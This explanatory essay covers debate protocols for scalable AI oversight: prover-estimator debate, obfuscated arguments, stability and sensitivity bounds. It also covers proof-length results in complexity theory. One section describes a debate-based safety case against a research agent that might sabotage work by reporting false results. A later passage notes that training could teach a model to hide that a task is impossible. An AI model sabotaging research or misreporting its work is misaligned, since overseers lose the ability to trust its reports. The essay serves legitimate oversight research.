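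The post argues that such a breakdown should always exist. Human thought and AI are both forms of computation, and computer scientists widely believe that any general-purpose form of computation can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. That slowdown could still be very large. If it squares the number of steps, a million steps for the AI become a trillion for a person. The post suggests that the version a person can check could be about as long as all the text the model was trained on, even though the model learned a quick shortcut from that text.

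Alice can save work by expanding only the disputed step if Bob knows which step to dispute. Suppose her argument has 10,000 steps, and each expands into 10,000 steps a person could judge. The full text has 100 million steps, but writing out her argument and expanding one step takes only 20,000. However, the heuristics may also return "I don't know" for the steps in her argument. Alice can then fill in the answers anyway and get exactly one wrong, and neither debater will know which, just as neither knows the factors of RSA-2048. Bob then needs all 10,000 steps expanded, so Alice saves nothing.

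The doubly-efficient rules therefore can't accept answers that an AI reaches through learned shortcuts and can't fully explain. The post suggests testing Alice on similar problems whose solutions Bob has planted, but this works only for some kinds of problem.

### Betting that a probability is wrong

In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues went back to expanding only part of the argument but changed who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the final subclaim.

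Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion, exactly one step is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to find the false step. Now he can give every step a 99% probability of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low for some step, she wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that it is too high also averages zero, so Alice can't benefit from a flaw she can't locate.

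Alice's reward over a whole debate has three parts, and whatever she gains, Bob loses:

1. At the start she receives a small reward that depends on how probable Bob thinks her answer is.
2. In each round she can bet that Bob is inconsistent, because his probabilities for the subclaims imply a higher or lower probability for the claim than the one he gave earlier.
3. At the end a person judges the last subclaim, and she earns the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly.

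The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob more than makes up for her earlier losses. In this invented example there is one round of splitting and the factor is 4, so the three parts are worth up to 1/16, 1/4 and 1:

| Case | Bob's probability for the conclusion | Bob's probability for the subclaim Alice picks | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
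| True conclusion, Bob admits it | 100% | 100% | 0.0625 |
| True conclusion with a stable argument, Bob denies it | 0% | 75% or less | 0.25 or more |
| True conclusion that needs all 100 steps, Bob denies it | 0% | 99% | 0.01 |
| False conclusion, one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which | 0% | 99% | 0 |

Bob can deny a true conclusion that has a stable argument only by being badly wrong about at least one subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim and scores 0.25, so Bob would have lost less by admitting the truth. But if the conclusion depends on all 100 steps, Bob can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. He is off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice scores 0.01 and Bob does better by denying the truth.

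Bob's numbers are the same in the last two rows. The rules defeat the obfuscated lie by rewarding Alice only when she can point to a sizeable error in Bob's probabilities, but an honest Alice with a fragile proof can't do that either. Soundness therefore holds even when the argument is unstable, but completeness requires a stable one. Fragile but true conclusions add to the correct answers lost to rejection, since the debate gives no usable answer to those questions.

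The theorem also leaves open how Bob would find his probabilities. It shows that, with a limited amount of computing beyond what Alice uses, he can always give probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The proof constructs these probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the right answers, which nobody could do on a hard question because the debate is meant to find those answers. Training would have to discover Bob's strategy some other way. The computing he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰, so a real debate would have to spread 100 subclaims over several rounds.

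The debaters must also know much the same things. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post announcing the paper, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method assumes similar models with access to the same heuristics, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

### The correction of July 2026

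A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Both definitions limit how far the conclusion's probability can move when Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are slightly wrong. The first used conditional probabilities, which Bob estimates for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the marginal probabilities can shift the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε, however Bob links his errors.

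Linked errors can make a conclusion more likely to fail. Suppose three studies are all right, and a conclusion needs at least two of them. If Bob gives each study a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the conclusion fails 2.8% of the time. If he instead gives each of the three pairs a 5% chance of being wrong together, each study is still wrong 10% of the time, but the conclusion fails 15% of the time. If the first study is wrong, the second now has a 50% chance of being wrong too, so a definition that considers only small errors in conditional probabilities misses this case. Under the corrected definition, the argument has a ρ of 1.5, because 15% is 1.5 times 10%.

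The original theorem used a ρ of 1/2, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. The corrected definition lets them grow, but the more they may grow, the weaker the guarantee. After d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. That is 1/16 in the table above, where ρ is 4 and there is one round. With three rounds it would be 1/256, a much weaker training signal.

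### Two-thirds of the papers, or 50 of 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) gives simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed in advance how the answers combine, for example by majority vote. Bob calculates how fragile the split is, and if the fragility exceeds a set limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the current subclaim.

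Bob's calculation gives the fractional block sensitivity of the split, which is the same quantity as the corrected ρ. If a liar can arrange errors among the subclaims in any way that leaves each one wrong at most, say, 1% of the time, the sensitivity is the conclusion's highest possible error rate divided by that 1%.

To calculate an argument's sensitivity, ρ, Bob lists every set of subclaims where reversing all the answers together would change the conclusion. He gives each set a weight of zero or more, so that the sets containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight he can assign across all the sets. A standard result about such problems shows that Bob can pick a subclaim at random, using suitable probabilities, and have at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

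In the researchers' example, an AI has written a social science paper that makes a statistical assumption, and the assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim. If he checks eleven, he has more than a 95% chance of catching at least one. Eleven checks would also be enough if there were 9,900 papers and Alice said that two-thirds supported the assumption.

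Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim among the 50 would overturn the majority. Each paper Bob picks has only a 2% chance of being the false one, and eleven picks would catch it about a fifth of the time. To be certain, he has to check all 50. The sensitivity is therefore 50, and under a limit of 4 Alice loses immediately, even if exactly 50 papers support the assumption and she has described them all correctly.

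### Why a long proof gains nothing

The reduction in checking multiplies over several rounds. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims three times, the complete argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims. With a sensitivity of 4 in each round, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false conclusion. Running 191 debates raises that minimum to 95%, and each debate needs at most one human judgement.

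If a proof depends on all q of its steps, reversing any step overturns the conclusion, so the proof has a sensitivity of q. Bob can do no better than pick a step at random. With three rounds of 99 necessary steps each, the chance of catching a lie is 1 in 970,299, so the debate is no faster than checking everything.

Splitting a proof into fewer parts at a time doesn't help. A proof of 1,024 steps can be divided in two ten times. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes a limit of 4, but the sensitivities still multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the rules allow three rounds and a sensitivity of 4, Alice can present a proof with at most 64 necessary steps, but she can also present an argument from two-thirds majorities that rests on 970,299 final claims. These rules reject a correct answer much more because of how its parts depend on one another than because of its length.

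For arguments that qualify, the new rules give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They protect against a false answer to each question, while the earlier theorem covers only the average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder. Since Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims combine, a stronger Alice gains nothing from knowing where the flaw is.

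### A limit on all such rules

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better, assuming Bob and the judge act as a single honest checker. This checker can see the whole argument and exchange any messages with Alice, but it can learn human verdicts on the final claims only by asking about them one at a time.

Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ over d rounds. However the checker chooses its questions, it will rarely look at some set of final claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false. With m questions, its chance of accepting the conclusion when the argument is correct is therefore within m/ρᵈ of its chance in some case where the conclusion is false. To give the right verdict at least 95% of the time in both cases, it needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. That is 58 questions if ρᵈ is 64, and about 873,000 for the three rounds of 99 necessary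 steps.

The assumption, which all earlier theory of debate shares, is that human judgement is a black box that one can question but not look inside. If someone could write down exactly how people reach their judgements, other methods would become available, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible.

The limit doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the limit counts Bob's own predictions of human verdicts as well as the questions that go to a person. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the 970,299-step proof with a single human judgement, but the debaters would have to write out and examine every step. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore still accept a correct proof that is fragile but short enough to write out, while the newer rules can accept a stable argument that is too long to write out. None of the three sets of rules will accept an argument that is both fragile and too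 long to write out.

### Do fragile arguments deserve suspicion?

Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural. They say one should be "very suspicious" of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly note that researchers who combine many studies in a scientific review routinely drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and that readers rightly worry if it does.

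Arithmetic supports this view, because small doubts add up as they did in the physics debates. If people get each of 1,000 independent judgements right 99.9% of the time, the chance that they get all of them right is only 37%. Little is lost by rejecting such an argument, because a careful reader would have had to remain unsure anyway.

However, this arithmetic depends on the judgements being fuzzy. Sensitivity measures only how the steps combine, so a mathematical proof with 1,000 steps has the same sensitivity whether a tired student or a computer checks them. If each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a mistake, the proof has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing any. A correct long proof can therefore be among the best reasons to believe something, even though it is as fragile as an argument can be.

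The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper suggests using Lean for mathematical subclaims, which deals with this exception, but only for statements that someone has written in a formal language. If a program checks all 1,000 steps, the debate can treat the whole proof as one subclaim, and the sensitivity of the steps no longer matters.

Many useful answers outside mathematics are fragile for the same reason. The conference schedule with 200 requirements has a sensitivity of 200 because it has to meet them all. Each requirement is an unambiguous comparison of times or rooms. The claim that a program has no security holes has the same form, and one bad line can make it false. People can't avoid such claims by demanding stable arguments, because the question is whether everything is in order.

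Contracts are the hardest case for the view that fragile arguments deserve suspicion. They are fragile and depend on human judgement throughout, yet they were the 2023 paper's main example of what debate should be able to check. A lawyer may well doubt that a 300-page contract contains no mistakes, but companies have to sign contracts, and a method that excludes long ones leaves them with only the lawyer's reading.

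### Can redundancy repair a long proof?

The PCP theorem in computer science gives a way to make a fragile proof robust. It shows that a prover can rewrite any proof of a precisely defined statement so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a useful chance of catching a false proof. The rewriting adds redundancy, which spreads the effect of any error over much of the text.

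This method needs an exact definition of a correct step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, and so is the theorem that a single prover can convince a limited verifier of anything in PSPACE. This kind of redundancy can therefore repair a formal proof, but it doesn't work for a contract or a caffeine review, where someone has to judge the steps.

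Ordinary redundancy, in the form of more evidence, does apply to fuzzy steps. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a result that uses John von Neumann's idea for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Alice supports each basic claim with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. If an argument needs 100 steps and a single piece of evidence for each is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 100 are right is about 1 in 38,000. With 11 independent pieces of evidence for each step, it rises to 97%.

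Voting on each step makes an honest conclusion more reliable, but it protects much less against a liar. The argument now rests on 1,100 pieces of evidence, and six false ones about the same step are enough to overturn it. A random check has a 1 in 183 chance of finding one of those six, compared with a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw in the original argument. Voting has therefore made the argument slightly more fragile by the corrected definition, which allows for linked errors.

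More evidence helps against a liar when the conclusion no longer depends on every step, as with the two-thirds of published papers. Barnes suggested in a comment on the post that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Some questions allow this, such as one about a melting iceberg, where the answer might follow from a calculation of forces, from energy conservation and from a kitchen experiment, but a schedule with 200 requirements can't be checked by separate routes like these.

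Independence is also hard to establish. If 11 studies all used the same faulty data set, a vote among them is no better than one study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't detect this, so someone has to know where the evidence came from. Plentiful evidence is also useless if the debaters can't evaluate it. Irving noted that certain algebraic tricks always produce plenty of independent evidence for a claim. The theorem rules out these tricks by requiring that Alice know the answer to every subclaim she puts forward.

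### How much the 2025 result should change

The best-known criticism of prover-estimator debate came from Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano five years earlier. Commenting on the announcement, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think the paper should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. Barnes also called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

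Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why. Pfau expected most people who knew of the problem to change their minds considerably on learning that it threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem. A judge could already ignore every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled, but the difficulty was keeping the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new rules solved the examples in the 2020 report. An argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps, was still "out".

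The table above supports Barnes on this point, since Bob gives the same numbers for an honest 100-step proof and an obfuscated one. Pfau also has a point, because "ignore suspicious arguments" is vague advice. The 2025 rules replaced it with a condition that researchers can state exactly and a reward that could in principle train a model. The October 2026 lower bound made the criticism more precise by showing that if human judgement is treated as a black box, some fragile arguments will take a lot of work to check under any rules.

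Neither theorem shows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments, which determines how much is lost by rejecting unstable ones. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find but acknowledged that they might be rare. Pfau proposed measuring how common questions with stable arguments are by using test questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could then offer a different correct proof, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

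### A safety case with an empty box

Plans for using debate already include the stability condition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Their example of a training method is prover-estimator debate. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper.

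The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers almost all the time.
3. The agent won't become much less accurate once it is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate the few mistakes that remain.

Stability comes under the second claim. Debate is meant to reach the same answers as a process that examines every argument and counterargument, which would take an impossible amount of computation. Training can only approximate that process, so small errors in the probabilities must not change the result. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that this holds, so they leave the box for that evidence blank in the sketch.

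They argue that the gap affects usefulness more than safety, since prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is unstable. But they accept that the method would not be very useful if this happened on a large share of questions. They also expect that some truths can be known only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think this may be especially common in AI research, where people often find it hard to defend their taste in problems and plans step by step.

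Their final check on the agent's work shows how debate could reject more sound papers. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, on questions such as whether it contains any untrue claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Each extra debate gives a sound paper another chance to fail. The question about untrue claims is also fragile, because a single untrue claim changes the answer. The longer a paper is, the harder it is to defend under these rules, even if all of it is correct.

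## True statements with no short written proof

Debate rules reject some correct answers because the only known arguments for them are long and fragile, but someone might still find a better argument for any of these answers. In mathematics, a formal proof has a definite length, so researchers can sometimes prove that a statement has no short one.

Arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers, contains true statements with no short proof. It follows from work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 that no program can decide whether any given arithmetic statement is provable. If we could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide this by trying every text up to that limit. So no such calculation is possible. Some provable statement therefore has a shortest proof more than a million times as long as the statement itself,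 and the same is true for a trillion or any other multiple.

This argument assumes a fixed list of axioms and rules. With a different list, the same statement may have a much shorter proof.

### Eleven sessions in ten rooms

Suppose a conference organiser asks an AI system to fit 11 sessions into ten rooms at 10:00, and it correctly answers that this is impossible. The system can justify this in one line by pointing out that there are more sessions than rooms. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle. If n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, at least two of them share a hole.

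The justification is far longer if the checker accepts only resolution, a simple proof system that many automated reasoning programs build on. Resolution works with clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". Its one rule is that "A or x" and "B or not x" together give "A or B". A resolution proof shows that something is impossible by deriving a contradiction from clauses that describe it.

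Nine clauses describe three pigeons in two holes with no sharing. Three clauses, one per pigeon, put that pigeon in hole 1 or hole 2. The other six, one for each pair of pigeons and each hole, forbid that pair from sharing that hole. From "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" and "pigeon 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1", the rule gives "pigeon 1 is in hole 2, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". A few more steps like this reach a contradiction. For 11 pigeons and ten holes, the description has 561 clauses, which is still short.

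Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle for n holes grows exponentially with n. He considered the near misses, arrangements that leave out one pigeon and give each of the others its own hole. Every resolution proof must contain some very long clauses, and each of these can deal with only a tiny share of the near misses, so the proof needs exponentially many of them. One standard proof tracks which sets of holes the pigeons could occupy, and its length grows roughly like 2ⁿ. For 100 holes, that is about 10³⁰ clauses.

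Stephen Cook had already found a short proof in 1976 by adding one rule, which lets the proof introduce abbreviations. The proof assumes that n + 1 pigeons fit in n holes without sharing. Each round moves any pigeon in the last hole to the last pigeon's hole, then removes the last hole and the last pigeon. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still without sharing. The abbreviations describe the new arrangement in terms of the old one. After n − 1 rounds, two pigeons are left with one hole, which contradicts the assumption. The proof's length grows roughly as n⁴, which is 100 million for 100 holes, ignoring constant factors.

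Sam Buss showed in 1987 that short proofs don't need abbreviations either. They exist in Frege systems, which use the ordinary textbook rules for "and", "or" and "not". But in the 1990s researchers found that the proofs become exponentially long again if formulas can nest "and" and "or" only to a fixed depth.

Whether an answer can be justified in a short space depends on the checker. A verifier that accepts only resolution proofs would have to reject the correct answer about 100 rooms, but one extra rule allowing abbreviations would let it accept that answer. The rule is safe because an abbreviation only names something the proof could already describe.

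### Gödel's speed-up

Other additions to a proof system require more trust. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger system can enormously shorten the proofs of statements that a weaker one can already prove. As an example, he compared arithmetic with a system that also covers sets of numbers. For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements are provable in both systems but need more than f(L) lines in arithmetic, where L is the length in lines of the statement's shortest proof in the stronger system. Gödel gave no proof, and Buss published a full one in 1994.

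If arithmetic is consistent, the sentence "This sentence has no proof in arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" is true and so has no short proof. Logicians know how to write such a sentence as a statement about numbers. If it had a proof that short, one could also prove in arithmetic that the proof exists, and so that the sentence is false, which would make arithmetic inconsistent.

The sentence does have a long proof. There are only finitely many texts with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so the sentence can be proved by checking every one and confirming that none of them proves it. Nobody could write this proof down, because it would have far more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. But anyone who adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom can turn the argument in the last paragraph into a formal proof of manageable length.

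The short proof is useless to a checker who doesn't accept the new axiom. Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The physicist in Barnes's example had a similar problem with a judge who didn't trust arguments about energy.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Logicians designed that sentence to have a long proof, but Ronald Graham's question about Pythagorean triples arose in ordinary mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Graham asked whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and he offered $100 for the answer.

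In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can colour each whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. The first half of the result has a short proof, a list of 7,824 colours that fits in 978 bytes. Anyone can check it by going through the triples. For the second half, they had to exclude all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. They wrote the problem as a logical formula with two clauses for each triple, one to stop it from being all red and one to stop it from being all blue. They then split the problem into about a million cases, which a program solved in about two days on 800 processor cores.

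The resulting proof took up almost 200 terabytes. The program that found it was complicated and might have contained bugs, so the team had it record every inference, and a separate, much simpler program checked each one. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could reconstruct the proof. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later checked the result with a program they had proved correct in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. They used Coq to prove that the formula correctly expresses the original question, too.

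A mechanical checker can therefore accept an answer whose proof no person could read in a lifetime. But nobody has shown that the proof has to be that long. The proof format allows abbreviations like Cook's, and someone may find one that shortens the proof to a few pages.

### Does every impossibility have a short proof?

In the colouring problem, a colouring that takes up less than a kilobyte proves that the task is possible, but the known proof of impossibility takes up terabytes. One of the main open questions in complexity theory is whether this gap in proof length is unavoidable.

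A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for its variables makes it true. That choice is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. If every unsatisfiable formula also has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, NP and coNP are the same.

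Cook and Robert Reckhow made this precise in the 1970s. They defined a proof system as any fast checking program that never accepts a proof of a false claim and accepts at least one proof of every true one. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) uses the usual terminology, in which a system is polynomially bounded if, for some constant c, every true claim of length L has a proof of length at most Lᶜ. NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system for unsatisfiable formulas is polynomially bounded.

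Haken's theorem shows that some true statements have no short proof in resolution. To prove that NP and coNP differ, someone would have to show the same for every possible proof system, including those nobody has invented. Researchers are a long way from this. *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems and the lower bound problem for AC⁰[p]-Frege systems* (2026) still treats the question as open for a system with limited nesting that can also count remainders, such as whether a number of true statements is odd or even. No one has proved that any family of formulas needs very long proofs in an unrestricted Frege system.

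Candidates for true statements with no short proof include statements that a particular function can be computed only by a very large circuit. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) sets out a conjecture, named after Jan Krajíček and Alexander Razborov, that none of these statements has a proof of polynomial length in a Frege system with abbreviations. If so, some truths about how hard other problems are would have no short proof in such a system.

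Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. Proving this would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem. Their expectation deserves some weight, but many of them also relied on a hypothesis that was disproved in October 2026.

### What the October 2026 algorithms changed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that any algorithm for deciding whether a formula with at most three entries per clause is satisfiable must take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed limit on clause length and also counts a formula's solutions. Its running time is at most a polynomial factor times 2^(C × n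 × log log n / √(log n)), for some constant C.

The algorithms also limit how long proofs need to be. If a correct algorithm finds no solutions, a complete record of its run proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, since a checker can confirm each step. Every unsatisfiable formula with short clauses therefore has a proof shorter than 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough, however small c is. This refutes the Nondeterministic Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 2016 conjecture that no proof system could do much better than 2ⁿ for formulas with sufficiently long clauses.

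These proofs are still far from short. For a million variables, a proof of length n³ would have about 2⁶⁰ symbols, while the new limit is about 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, even with its hidden constant set to 1. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the new exponent grows faster than n to any power below 1, such as n⁰·⁹⁹. The result therefore does not refute a 1990 hypothesis that rules out only running times with such a power in the exponent.

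The hidden constant is also large. Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants through OpenAI's proof in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, they found that the proof guarantees no improvement on trying all 2ⁿ possibilities unless the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which would make the formula too long for anyone to write down. Their figure applies only to OpenAI's proof, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) has since reduced the corresponding sizes for Anthropic's proof.

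Haken's theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on any hypothesis. The new algorithms must use steps that resolution can't simulate efficiently. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all random formulas with enough clauses per variable need exponentially long resolution proofs. For large enough formulas, a record of the new algorithm's run is shorter than these proofs, so translating it into resolution would make it enormously longer.

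A short proof can be hard to find even when one exists. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the new algorithms to any task of the form "guess an answer, then check it", including deciding whether a statement has a proof that a given program can check in t steps. Trying all possible proofs could take about 2ᵗ attempts. The paper's method reduces the exponent from t to a constant times t/√(log t), which is still infeasible for a proof of any real length. So when a model gives a correct answer without a short justification, one may exist but be infeasible to find.

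### Checking a claim by asking questions

A checker doesn't always need a written proof. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, and the relabelling is a short proof that they are isomorphic. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic is sometimes just as easy. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but the hexagon contains no triangle.

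For harder pairs of graphs, nobody knows an easily computed feature that always reveals the difference. *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) describes graph isomorphism as one of a handful of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm but are not known to be among the hardest in NP.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described how a powerful prover can convince a much weaker verifier that two graphs differ:

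1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles that graph's labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always gives the right answer. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one is just as likely to have come from the other, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier only has to shuffle a graph 20 times and compare the answers with the coin tosses.

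The coin tosses have to stay secret, because a prover who saw them could always answer correctly. Nobody else has reason to trust a record of the exchange, because the verifier knows the tosses and could have written the same record without a prover. An auditor would have to question the prover again to confirm the claim.

A verifier can confirm that two graphs are non-isomorphic by asking a prover questions. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such pair, but one may still exist. Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek showed that, if a plausible assumption about circuits holds, every pair of non-isomorphic graphs has a proof of polynomial length. In November 2026, *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) improved the best unconditional limit on proof length by giving a faster algorithm, since a record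 of the algorithm's run is a proof. With all hidden constants set to 1, the limit for graphs with 1,000 points falls from about 10¹⁴³ steps to about 5 × 10²⁰.

A verifier can also question a prover to check that a formula is unsatisfiable, though some unsatisfiable formulas may have no short proof in any system. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check how many solutions a formula has. The verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. If the formula has n variables, the prover claims that the polynomial's values over all 2ⁿ choices add up to 0, which would mean that the formula has no solutions.

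The prover adds up the values with one variable left open and sends the result as a polynomial in that variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then replaces the variable with a random number. The prover must then justify the polynomial's value at that number, and the two repeat the process with the next variable. When no variables remain, the verifier calculates the final value directly from the formula.

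A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the random number almost always leaves the prover with another false value to defend. This continues until the last value fails to match. If a formula has 100 variables and 400 clauses, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of fooling the verifier is at most 100 × 400 / 2¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁶. However, the prover may have to add up astronomically many values.

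### Ordinary questions

The theorems about proof length describe how long proofs must get, in the worst case, as statements get longer. They can't show that a particular diagnosis or business plan has no short justification. Even in formal logic, any single true statement has a one-line proof in a system that includes it as an axiom, which is why researchers study whole families of statements.

Large problems can also be easy to justify if they have a simple structure. *Short Resolution Refutations for CNFs with Bounded Weighted Incidence Treewidth* (2026) shows that unsatisfiable formulas have fairly short resolution proofs if the network of links between their variables and clauses is close to a tree and their clauses aren't too long. A conference with separate buildings and few shared speakers might produce a formula like this. Random formulas usually lack this structure, so hard cases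 are not just rare exceptions.

In everyday work too, it can be harder to show that a task is impossible than to show that it is possible. A model that finds a conference schedule can show it to the organiser, who only has to compare it with the list of requirements. A model that correctly reports that no schedule will work may have nothing the organiser can check as easily. If developers reward only answers that a checker can confirm quickly, they may teach the model to avoid saying that a task is impossible, even when it is.

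People who argue in ordinary language don't follow a fixed list of rules. They can appeal to anything the listener already accepts, so their arguments can be much shorter than formal ones, but nothing guarantees that each step is sound. The method for counting solutions doesn't work on such arguments, because a verifier can't turn a human judgement into a polynomial.

The shuffling test is easier to adapt. Someone who claims that two wines taste different may be unable to describe the difference, but a friend can secretly pour one of them, ask which it is, and repeat this 20 times. A perfect score is very good evidence that the taster can tell them apart. It doesn't show that the taster did so by taste, because one bottle may have been colder. Similarly, a model that distinguishes between two diseases on X-rays could pass such a test by reading the ward labels. Random relabelling provably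 removes every such clue from graphs, but nobody can prove that every clue has been removed from wine or X-rays.

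## AI proofs that machines verify before people understand them

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. People claim to have proved it every year, but Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that this proof came without a paper. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean.

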